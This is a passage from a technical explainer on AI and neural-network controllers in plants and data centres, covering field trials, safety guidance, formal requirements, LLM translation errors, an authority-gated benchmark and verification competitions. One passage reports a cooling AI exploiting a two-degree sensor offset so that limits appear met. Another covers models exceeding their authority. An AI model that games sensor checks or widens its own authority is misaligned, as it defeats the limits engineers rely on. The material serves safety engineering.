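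Luo and colleagues could easily guarantee that the AI respected 59 limits on its settings, such as the highest setpoint for a chiller, because the software discarded every combination of settings that broke one. They could not guarantee another 24 limits, which applied to measurements such as the water temperature over the following minutes. These measurements depend on the weather and on the lasting effects of earlier actions, so the software could only predict them. It used ten neural networks and added a margin where their predictions disagreed. In the trials, the AI met the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did.

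Writing the limits down was hard. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every constraint in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the AI no permitted action, so control went back to the old rules. Some also barred the AI from sensible actions that the old controller took, so the engineers relaxed those limits.

In one case, the chilled water supplied to the building was not supposed to exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C). A chiller's own sensor read two degrees Fahrenheit higher than the sensor on the supply pipe, and the AI learned to set that chiller to 47 °F, which made the supply sensor show exactly 45. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful discovery, which it is if the supply sensor is right. If the supply sensor is wrong, the water is two degrees too warm while every check passes. An optimiser that gains from running close to a limit will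 also gain from any sensor error that makes the limit look further away.

Both systems have successors. In April 2026, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* still described reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as being at an early stage. By August, Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* reported that the company had extended its reinforcement-learning control, trained in a simulator, to its air-cooled data centres. In a pilot, it had cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. Most of Meta's newest data centres for AI use liquid cooling instead. Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 account, now runs Phaidra, a company that works on liquid cooling (*Breakthrough AI-driven liquid cooling management*). In March 2026, Phaidra announced AI control of liquid cooling on Nvidia systems in production, together with CoreWeave and Applied Digital (*News & announcements*).

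The percentages need some caution. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's best-known figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy from the 2016 advice, for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) adds that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at another operator's site. Savings will be larger when they are measured against badly tuned rules. Luo and colleagues had the old controller tuned before the trial, which makes their smaller numbers more convincing. However, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, their evidence comes from two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

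### Direct control of valves

With direct actuation, there is no local controller between the AI and the valve. Only the valve's physical speed, any clamps and rate limits on the command, and the interlocks still limit how the valve moves. The advantage is that the AI can coordinate movements that separate control loops handle badly.

That was the reason for using it at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Ordinary automatic control could not keep the liquid level steady and also make full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that supplied the AI, reports that a reinforcement-learning controller first ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022, and that ENEOS formally adopted it after about a year of further tests. The announcement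 gives a 40% reduction in steam, but according to a footnote this is relative to the steam formerly used to maintain the liquid level, so it doesn't apply to the whole plant.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how ENEOS gave the AI control in stages. Engineers first trained it on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the accepted ones into the control system. After that, it moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with all existing alarms and interlocks active. As Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS put it, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". By 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years.

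The six months of review were meant both to test the model and to build operators' trust in it, but operators who trust the model are more likely to approve its recommendations without careful checking. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have had about 17,500 to review. Once the AI took over, operators instead doubted moves that were fine. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall operators phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had never considered. Operators who can't tell an unfamiliar good move from a fault are an unreliable safeguard, whereas an interlock responds to the liquid level whether or not anyone understands the move.

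In October 2025 Yokogawa took the same technology to Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents now control the removal of acid gases (Yokogawa, 2025). The engineers again trained the agents in a simulator, extended their control in three phases and connected them through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. In the first results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity, but the detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement. Other suppliers are moving in the same direction. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports on a system for the petrochemical company Borouge International.

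### What a clean record leaves open

The staff at Yokkaichi put the reliability of their AI at 100%, which is understandable after years of trouble-free operation, but the record supports a weaker claim. A system that fails dangerously once in ten years on average has about a two in three chance of running for four years without such a failure. Shorter trials provide even weaker evidence. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports 2,000 hours of tests in a working data centre, with energy savings of 14 to 21% and no violation of safety or operating constraints. Those tests covered about twelve weeks, too short a period to include a full year's weather or most equipment faults.

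A record without incidents also reflects the limits, interlocks and operators, as well as the AI. If a clamp corrected the AI every afternoon, the plant would have no incidents even though the AI made errors every day. It would be more informative to know how often a limit changed a command, how often control fell back to the old rules, and how close the plant came to triggering its interlocks. The public accounts of the Google and ENEOS systems describe savings and safeguards but do not report these measures.

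An AI's operating record may not apply to a later version. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown, but in later interviews it described a new version that started in April 2022, after such a shutdown. If the new version behaves differently, the 35 days before it are evidence only about the old one. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so no single version ran for long. Fixed limits, such as the tank's interlock, avoid this problem because they don't depend on the version of the AI.

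### The guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance on AI in industrial control. They advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They also recommend thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and a failsafe that restores ordinary automation or manual operation. ENEOS, Google, and Luo and colleagues all built in such a fallback, but none kept a person in the loop for each action, so their designs follow the advice on fallbacks more closely than that on human approval.

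The agencies place predictive machine learning close to the equipment, for uses such as detecting anomalies, and language models mostly in business systems that work on exported data. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions because AI can hallucinate and may be too unreliable for critical decisions.

Optimising within limits differs from making safety decisions because wrong answers have different consequences. If the tank's setpoint is capped at 77.5 °C, the AI's worst choice wastes coolant or spoils a batch, and the guarantee that the tank stays within 80 °C doesn't depend on that choice. The AI would be making a safety decision if it could raise the cap to 79 °C, or declare an interlock's trip a false alarm and close the valve again. The distinction depends on what the AI can change, not on what kind of AI it is. It also holds only if the limits are sufficient.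 With the cap at 79 °C, an ordinary setpoint change took the tank to 81.5 °C.

The language model that Alhazmi tested had no direct access to the valves, but it acted during upsets, when the choice between two permitted actions may decide whether the plant recovers. Limits designed for normal operation do not make that choice harmless, so an engineer who wants to let the model make it has to show that the limits still suffice after a fault.

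## Writing the safety requirement in checkable form

To show that a set of limits is sufficient, someone first has to state exactly what the limits must prevent. For the example tank, the requirement is a single inequality, which the earlier sections took as given. In a real plant, several specialists have to work out the requirement, and if they get it wrong, even a valid proof doesn't show that the plant is safe.

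### From a hazard study to a formula

Engineers start with a hazard study, listing what could go wrong, what could trigger it and how bad it would be. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, they then identify safety functions for each hazard, which are things some system must do to prevent or stop it. They divide these functions among electronic controls, other technology such as relief valves, and external measures, so only some of them constrain an AI's instructions.

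For those that do, Fink and colleagues describe a procedure with three roles, which newer standards on AI in safety-related systems recommend. A functional safety engineer derives a high-level requirement from the risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete condition on the plant, and a formal-methods expert encodes that condition for a verification tool.

Suppose the tank's liquid decomposes just above 80 °C and the gas could burst the vessel. The safety engineer writes "the liquid must not decompose". The control engineer changes this to "the temperature must never exceed 80 °C", and specifies the thermometer and the operating modes. The formal-methods expert writes

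G (*T* ≤ 80)

where G means "at all times from now on". The control engineer also has to decide whether one reading a minute is enough. It is if the temperature moves in only one direction between readings. In a plant with faster swings, the temperature could pass the limit and return between two acceptable readings.

Fink and colleagues expect several rounds of revision because the three professions use different concepts. One of their example functional requirements is that a temperature "should stabilize around 30 °C". A control engineer may assume some overshoot, but the formal-methods expert has to ask how much is allowed and for how long.

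### Input-output properties, invariants and temporal logic

An input-output property constrains a single decision by the controller. It requires that for every input in one set, the output lies in another. For a neural network that controls the tank, the property could be "whenever the reading is 78 °C or above, the network commands an opening of at least 0.5". Checking this requires no plant model, but the tank can still overheat even when the property holds. If the tank is at 79 °C with the valve shut and the network commands 0.5, the valve opens only to 0.2 in the first minute, and the worst disturbance takes the tank to 80.5 °C.

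An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds for ever. The requirement *T* ≤ 80 is not an invariant of the tank, because whether the temperature can stay within the limit also depends on the valve opening *u*. The engineer therefore needs a stronger condition:

*T* ≤ 80, *T* ≤ 78.5 + 5*u* and *T* ≤ 78 + 10*u*

If a state meets all three inequalities, opening the valve at full speed leads to another state that meets them, even under the worst disturbance. For example, if the tank is at 79 °C with the valve at 0.1, the next state is at most 80 °C with the valve at 0.3, which also meets them. A checker that accepts only valve openings that keep the inequalities true therefore keeps the tank at or below 80 °C indefinitely. The three inequalities describe the tank's entire safe set.

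Requirements about order and timing need temporal logic. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, work with signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities. Its operators include G[*a*,*b*], "at all times between *a* and *b* from now", and F[*a*,*b*], "at some time between *a* and *b* from now". With time in minutes, the rule that the tank must cool to 77 °C within five minutes of any reading of 78 °C or more becomes

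G (*T* ≥ 78 → F[0,5] (*T* ≤ 77))

The arrow means "if … then". The tank can only just meet this requirement. If it starts at 78 °C with the valve shut, the backup rule brings it to 75.5 °C in the fifth minute, even under the worst disturbance.

### Safety and progress

All the tank's requirements so far are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A progress (or liveness) property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the tank reaching 75 °C so that production can start. The two need separate statements because a controller that keeps the coolant valve fully open forever satisfies the temperature limit but makes no product.

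The two requirements also differ in how a violation shows. The tank breaks its temperature limit at a definite minute, but no minute can establish that it has violated "eventually reaches 75 °C", because it might still warm up later.

This is one reason why shields, the components that restrict a learned controller's actions, have mostly enforced safety. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives another. For safety, a shield can allow every action that keeps the plant in its safe set and block the rest. Progress has no such simple rule. Waiting one more minute never violates a progress requirement, even though waiting for ever does, so the designer has to choose when the shield steps in. The paper's shield gradually shifts the controller's choices towards actions that make progress, with an adjustable strength. It was demonstrated on a simulated robot in a small grid, with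 a complete map of the possible moves. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, 2025) describes a shield that revises its specification when the surroundings stop behaving as assumed, and weakens the progress goals only if necessary. It was tested on a video game and a model of a mine pump.

Setting a deadline is often simpler in a plant. "Reach 75 °C within 60 minutes" is a safety property because it can fail at a definite time. With its valve shut, the tank warms by at least 1.5 degrees a minute, so it needs at most ten minutes to get from 60 °C to 75 °C. A shield can calculate how long the AI may delay before the shield has to take over.

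### How requirements go wrong

The best-known figures on specification errors come from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a study of control-system failures. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of about 15 of the 34 incidents (44%), which perfect programming would not have prevented. Changes after commissioning caused 20%, and design and implementation 15%. The sample is too small for precise percentages, and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE considered its lessons still valid in 2003.

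More recent evidence comes from CERN, whose engineers verify PLC programs for their own installations and for GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) reports that the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the engineers wanted but the written requirement was wrong. The paper gives no counts. Human programmers had evidently filled the gaps from their own understanding of the plant. If an optimiser is trained only against the written requirement, nothing in its training rewards filling those gaps.

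The hardest gap to find is a hazard that nobody listed. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* points out, when discussing vehicle requirements, that completeness can only be defined relative to something else, such as an earlier hazard analysis. Checking the tank's temperature formula therefore cannot reveal a hazard that the analysis missed, such as the coolant leak mentioned earlier.

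Another error is to limit the wrong quantity. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm worked as specified, but the designers needed to detect a loss of water.

Limits on actions can fail in the same way. A controller can satisfy a rule to command the valve fully open at 78 °C even if the valve is stuck, because the rule covers only the command and not the temperature, which determines the harm. A speed limit on a robot arm doesn't limit how hard the arm presses against something that cannot move.

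Units and operating modes cause subtler errors. If someone enters the tank's limit as 176, which is 80 °C in Fahrenheit, while the thermometer reports Celsius, the formula permits 176 °C. Modes matter because a limit that is right in production may be wrong during start-up or cleaning. Suppose operators rinse the empty tank with water at 90 °C. They could restrict the requirement to production:

G (production → *T* ≤ 80)

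But then the limit depends on a mode setting, and an AI with permission to change the mode could switch the limit off.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose one rule opens the tank's valve at 78 °C and another shuts it when the coolant supply runs low. If both conditions hold, a PLC program that applies the rules in sequence leaves the valve as the later rule set it, so the order of the rules determines whether the tank gets coolant. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest giving one rule priority, stating that the conditions cannot occur together if that is true, or writing each condition so that it excludes the other.

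Software can find many such errors before anyone builds a controller. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses a logic solver to look for rules that contradict each other, rules whose trigger can never occur, and rules that the others already imply. The last check would catch the Fahrenheit mistake if the solver also had the thermometer's range. If the range ends at 120 °C, every possible reading already satisfies a limit of 176 °C.

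A set of rules can be free of contradictions and still be impossible to guarantee. If the tank had to cool to 77 °C within four minutes instead of five, the rules would still be consistent, because with no disturbance it would reach 76 °C in time. But the worst disturbance would leave it at 78 °C. Engineers call such a requirement unrealisable. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes a check for this in FRET, a requirements tool used at NASA. The check exposed conflicts among the requirements for a robot that helps people dress, but it ignores probabilities, so it treats "in 99% of cases" as "always".

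### Translation by language models

Few plant engineers write temporal logic, so they may want a language model to do it for them. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. Depending on the model, 63 to 83% of the formulas were correct.

One typical mistake, which would be serious in a plant, involved a requirement that allowed manual override except under two conditions. The models often wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, override is allowed", which never forbids override. In the tank, the rule "the AI may control the valve, except at 78 °C or above" would become "if *T* < 78, the AI may control the valve". At 79 °C the "if" part is false, so the formula counts as satisfied even if the AI is still in control. The correct version is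 "if *T* ≥ 78, the AI may not control the valve".

Requirements with numbers and units seem to be harder. Ye and colleagues built a test set in which 73% of the requirements need a calculation, such as converting 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres or half an hour to 1,800 seconds. They trained a small model that leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software. On English requirements, it scored 51% under strict comparison with reference formulas, against 26% for Claude Opus 4.7. But when people judged the meaning of 100 sampled answers, both models scored 53%, so most of the small model's apparent advantage was in notation.

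Fixed rules can help get the structure of the formula right. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) collected 112 aerospace requirements, of which GPT-4o translated only 49 (44%) correctly. It found nearly all the individual facts but tended to lose the connections between them, such as an implied "eventually" or the meaning of "unless". Accuracy rose to 88.4% when a language model only sorted each requirement into a tree of conditions and a conventional program built the formula.

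Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so error rates may be lower now. But the remaining errors are hard to spot because a wrong formula can still be well formed, and people don't reliably catch them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether given formulas would keep a player safe and successful in a simple game. On average they were right 45% of the time, and they tended to approve invalid formulas.

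Testing a formula on examples is easier. A control engineer who can't read temporal logic can still say that the readings 75, 77, 79.5 and 81 °C must count as a violation, and software can then check whether the formula treats them as one. An example with the AI still in control at 79 °C would expose the faulty override rule. Examples cover only situations someone thought of, but they test the formula's meaning directly.

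### Requirements for a whole recommendation

When a language model advises on a fault, a temperature limit is not a sufficient safety requirement, because the advice may also rest on a broken sensor or exceed the model's authority. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) puts requirements on evidence and authority into checkable form by requiring each recommendation as a structured action record. The record contains the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks made, the authority claimed, the confidence, a way to reverse the action, and information for auditors. Fixed rules then compare the record with a plant profile that engineers wrote beforehand.

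The framework has three authority levels. At A0 the model may only advise, at A1 it may propose limited corrections for human approval, and at A2 it may propose actions within a predefined range. Authority can shrink during an incident, but the model cannot enlarge it by arguing that the situation demands more. Every record has to pass five gates:

| Gate | Condition |
|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the plant profile |
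| T1 | The evidence is available, valid and consistent with the plant's state |
| T2 | The record addresses the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action, or refers the decision upward |
| T3 | Authority, procedures and preconditions permit the action |
| T4 | The predicted physical consequences stay acceptable over a set period |

A record that fails any gate gets no overall score. A weighted average ranks the actions in the remaining records, with 30% of the weight on physical consequences. Without the gates, an action with disastrous physical consequences and perfect marks elsewhere would still score 70%, possibly more than a cautious, safe one.

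The plant profile or the evaluator's settings fix the period for T4, so the model cannot shorten it to hide a delayed effect. For example, if the tank is at 78 °C with the valve shut, opening the valve to 0.1 keeps the next reading at or below 80 °C. But under the worst disturbance, the tank reaches 81 °C a minute after that reading, even if the valve then opens at full speed. A one-minute check would therefore pass an action that a two-minute check would reject.

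Misra and colleagues score the diagnosis separately from the action. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor, then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow meter or comes too late. A model that cannot identify the fault can pass by recommending a hold or further checks. One of their distillation-column cases, D03, tests whether the model stays within its authority. The only acceptable response is to refer the problem to someone else, so a model that diagnoses the fault correctly but acts on it directly fails.

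So far the framework covers only two plant profiles, a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, both written by the same team. Misra and colleagues leave evaluations of actual language models to future work, so it is not yet known how often a correct diagnosis leads to an inadmissible action. All the test cases are public, so developers could tune a model to them. The framework does not measure how operators respond to the advice, and Misra and colleagues state that a pass is neither a safety certificate nor permission to deploy. If a profile omits a hazard, an action that causes it can pass every gate, so a profile needs as careful a hazard study as a formula does.

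## Proving properties of a neural-network controller

Some proofs about a trained network cover only the network and show which commands it can give for a range of readings. Others cover the network and the plant together and show which temperatures the tank can reach. Tools for the network alone can handle much larger networks, but their proofs don't show whether the tank stays at a safe temperature.

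### Bounding the output of a network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one is ReLU: ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network turns a reading *x*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, into the valve command

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

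and the requirement is *y* ≤ 0.6.

Interval propagation covers every value of *x* at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. ReLU(*x*) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(*x* − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5], so *y* lies in [−0.5, 1]. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement, because the calculation treats the two units as independent although both receive the same *x*. For *y* to reach 1, *x* would have to be 1 in one unit and at most 0.5 in the other.

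Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If *x* is at most 0.5, the unit ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is off and outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5. If *x* is larger, the unit is on and *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range is therefore [0, 0.5], and the requirement holds. The second case needs the algebra, because intervals alone would still allow *y* to reach 1. Cutting *x* into pieces 0.1 wide would also make the intervals tight enough, with five pieces for the upper half, but cutting each of six inputs into five pieces would produce 15,625 combinations.

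Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines, which keeps the connection to *x*. For any slope *α* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is at least *α*(*x* − 0.5), so *y* ≤ *x* − *α*(*x* − 0.5). This bound is largest at *x* = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5*α*. A slope of 0 gives the useless bound 1, but a slope of 1 gives 0.5 and proves the requirement without splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such slopes automatically to tighten the bounds. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up from layer to layer, so relaxation alone often fails.

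A solver encoding is exact. Write *r* for the output of ReLU(*x* − 0.5) and add a switch *δ* that must be 0 or 1:

*r* ≥ 0, *r* ≥ *x* − 0.5, *r* ≤ 0.5*δ*, *r* ≤ *x* − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *δ*)

If *δ* is 0, these inequalities force *r* = 0, and if *δ* is 1, they force *r* = *x* − 0.5. A standard optimisation program can then search for values that satisfy them and make *y* greater than 0.6. It finds none, which proves the requirement. Each unit that could be either on or off needs its own switch, so this method alone suits only small networks.

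Branch and bound combines these ideas. The tool first computes bounds that are quick to compute. If they are inconclusive, it splits an input range, or splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases, and bounds each part again. It stops when it has proved the requirement for every part or found an input that violates it. Fink and colleagues report that bounds alone are too loose for deep networks and exact solvers alone are too slow, and that the best current tools combine them.

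### How hard the problem is

Verifying a network with *n* undecided units can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. In their 2017 paper on the Reluplex solver, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a requirement is NP-complete, so no method is likely to avoid such growth in every case. A proposed violation is quick to check by running the network once, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

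One such problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "*p* or *q* or not *s*". A network can express this with units much like those in the valve example. For *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is zero only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero turns *x* into a true-or-false variable. The example condition becomes ReLU(*s* − *p* − *q*), which is zero exactly when the condition holds. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody has found a method that does.

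This result concerns the worst case, so a particular controller may still be easy to verify. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and each unit can be active or inactive, which gives about 10⁹⁰ conceivable cases. Early tools took from seconds to days per question, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, because bounds on the inputs of most units show whether they are active, so the tools don't have to check both cases.

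NP-completeness also makes it harder to prove that a network is safe than to prove that it is unsafe. An input that causes a violation is a short proof that the network is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to rule out violations for every input and may be too long to write down for some networks.

### What the tools solve

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify networks in isolation. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 sets of questions, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. Each question consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes, and each tool runs on a single rented computer. Of the 3,373 questions in the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 94%, the runner-up 92% and the third-placed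 tool 79%. The results of α,β-CROWN varied widely between sets:

| Task | Network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice | 300 units, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Electricity grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 parameters | 68 of 69 |
| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Image recognition, small transformers | about 70,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |
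| Image recognition, questions chosen to be hard | six networks | 38 of 60 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGGNet16, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small transformers, yet the tool answered every question about it. Difficulty depends more on the types of operation in the network and on how many units stay undecided over the range of inputs. For some of the VGGNet16 questions, that range covers changes to only a single pixel.

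The grid task is the closest to industrial optimisation. Its networks predict how to run a power system, and the tools check whether the predictions could break limits on voltage, generation or line flow by more than a set tolerance. The loads vary only around a known profile, but a plant operator would want a proof for the whole operating range. The overall score of 94% therefore does not estimate the chance that a tool can verify a new controller.

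In a plant, a wrong answer from a verification tool matters more than an unsolved question. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, but eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94, and an early version of Agate, which had a last-minute bug in how it reported violations, had 955.

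Even these counts may be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and detect a false proof only if another tool finds a violation. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, far more than the overall winner. But the designers of that set had removed the questions for which a search found a violation, so false proofs there would probably go unnoticed.

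The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. AI can evidently write a competitive verifier, but a competition record without errors doesn't show that a verifier's code is correct, whether AI or people wrote it.

### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the network that actually runs. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a network computes

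*y* = (*x* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

With exact arithmetic, *y* equals *x*. But in the common 32-bit format, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so for any *x* between 0 and 1 the sum rounds back to 100 million and *y* is 0. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could prove that the valve opens at least halfway whenever *x* is at least 0.5, even though the valve would stay shut.

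Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that the problem also affects ordinary trained networks. They took image classifiers that a supposedly exact verifier had declared robust and, through a systematic search, found images on which rounding made the declaration false. They also built networks designed to make another kind of verifier give wrong results.

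The organisers of the 2026 competition tightened the rules because of rounding. They now run each claimed violation on a fixed software version and check it against the original requirement. If the violation holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in these cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

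A plant engineer can avoid borderline cases by leaving a margin. If rounding changes the tank's valve command by at most 0.0001, it changes the temperature by at most 0.0005 °C a minute, so raising the disturbance bound from 0.5 to 0.5005 covers it. But someone has to prove the 0.0001 limit for the actual controller hardware, and the network with the large constant shows that such a limit can't be assumed. Some verifiers include rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card.

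Proof certificates guard against bugs in the verifier because a small trusted program can check them. For the valve, the certificate would list the split at *x* = 0.5 and the reason each part is safe: *y* = *x* ≤ 0.5 in one, *y* = 0.5 in the other. For larger networks, the certificate records the whole tree of splits. At the end of each branch, it gives a multiplier for each remaining inequality, so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. The checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions. Omri Isac and colleagues extended a verifier to produce such certificates in 2022.

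A valid certificate covers rounding in the running controller only if the inequalities include it. Certificates can also be very long because the safety proof can be very long. The competition's organisers want to require certificates eventually, but did not do so in the 2026 edition.

### CERN's cooling tower

Industrial controllers add another source of error, because someone has to translate the trained network into a PLC program. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for the network that imitates the predictive controller of a cooling tower at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. According to the CERN slides *BE ICS activities*, they compared four methods: nnenum, which analyses ReLU networks; Z3, a general-purpose logic solver; PLCverif, CERN's own checker for PLC programs; and ordinary testing.

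A tool such as nnenum analyses the network's design, so it can't detect an error in the network's translation into a PLC program. The files published as *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023) include a C version of the PLC program, which an existing checker for C programs can analyse.

One property was whether the network could ever command a fan speed within a certain range. This requires only one suitable input to exist, but verifiers prove statements about all inputs. Engineers can therefore use the verifier to try to prove the opposite, that every input leads to a speed outside the range. Any counterexample it finds is an input that produces a speed within the range.

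Checking the code directly catches translation errors, but it does not scale well. Fink and colleagues conclude from the literature and CERN's experience that general program checkers are unsuitable for deep networks or those with many inputs, because the number of states is enormous and floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation to analyse. The fan-speed property, like any input-output property, also does not establish that the tower keeps the water within its temperature limits. According to the undated slides, the network had not yet been deployed.

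### The network and the plant together

To prove a property of the temperature, a tool has to follow the control loop from the state to the network's command, to the next state, and back to the network. Reachability analysis does this for a whole set of starting states at once. After each step, it computes a new set that contains every state the plant could have reached and checks that no state in this set is unsafe.

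The enclosures can grow even when the plant doesn't drift. Suppose a one-unit network controls the example tank with the command

*u* = ReLU(0.1*T* − 7.1), but never more than 1

At 75 °C the controller commands 0.4, which holds the temperature steady if there is no disturbance. Putting the command into the tank's equation gives *T*(next) = 0.5*T* + 37.5 + *w*, so each minute the distance from 75 °C halves and the disturbance adds at most 0.5 degrees. If the tank starts between 74 and 76 °C with the valve at 0.4, it stays in that range for ever.

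Interval propagation gives a very different result. For temperatures from 74 to 76 °C, the command ranges from 0.3 to 0.5. If the calculation then treats temperature and command as independent, it includes the case of a hot tank with little coolant, and the temperature range after one minute is 73 to 77 °C. The range grows to 71.5 to 78.5 °C after two minutes and 69.25 to 80.75 °C after three. The analysis can then no longer rule out a breach of the 80 °C limit, although the real temperature never exceeds 76 °C.

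Better tools track how the command depends on the state and split the starting set into smaller pieces. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 control tasks, including a car that must keep its distance and a drone that must reach a set height. The networks are far smaller than the largest in VNN-COMP, with at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers, and the tasks last at most 40 seconds. All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes, each in less than four seconds of computing.

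The drone, which has 12 state variables, was harder. The tool CORA took 33 seconds of computing to prove that the drone reaches and holds its target height within five seconds. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six dimensions that vary.

No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft keeps to its speed limit for 40 seconds from every permitted start. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosures grew too large to prove that the limit holds. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original size. At least one tool settled each of the other tasks, in some cases by showing that the controller violates its requirement. The tools solved essentially the same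 tasks as in 2025, although JuliaReach became considerably faster on several of them.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation task where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states. JuliaReach could verify only the network trained on sets.

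The result also depends on how the proof models the controller's timing. Three tools proved that a network acting every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into its required range. The fourth, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails. A proof for a PLC must therefore model its real scan cycle.

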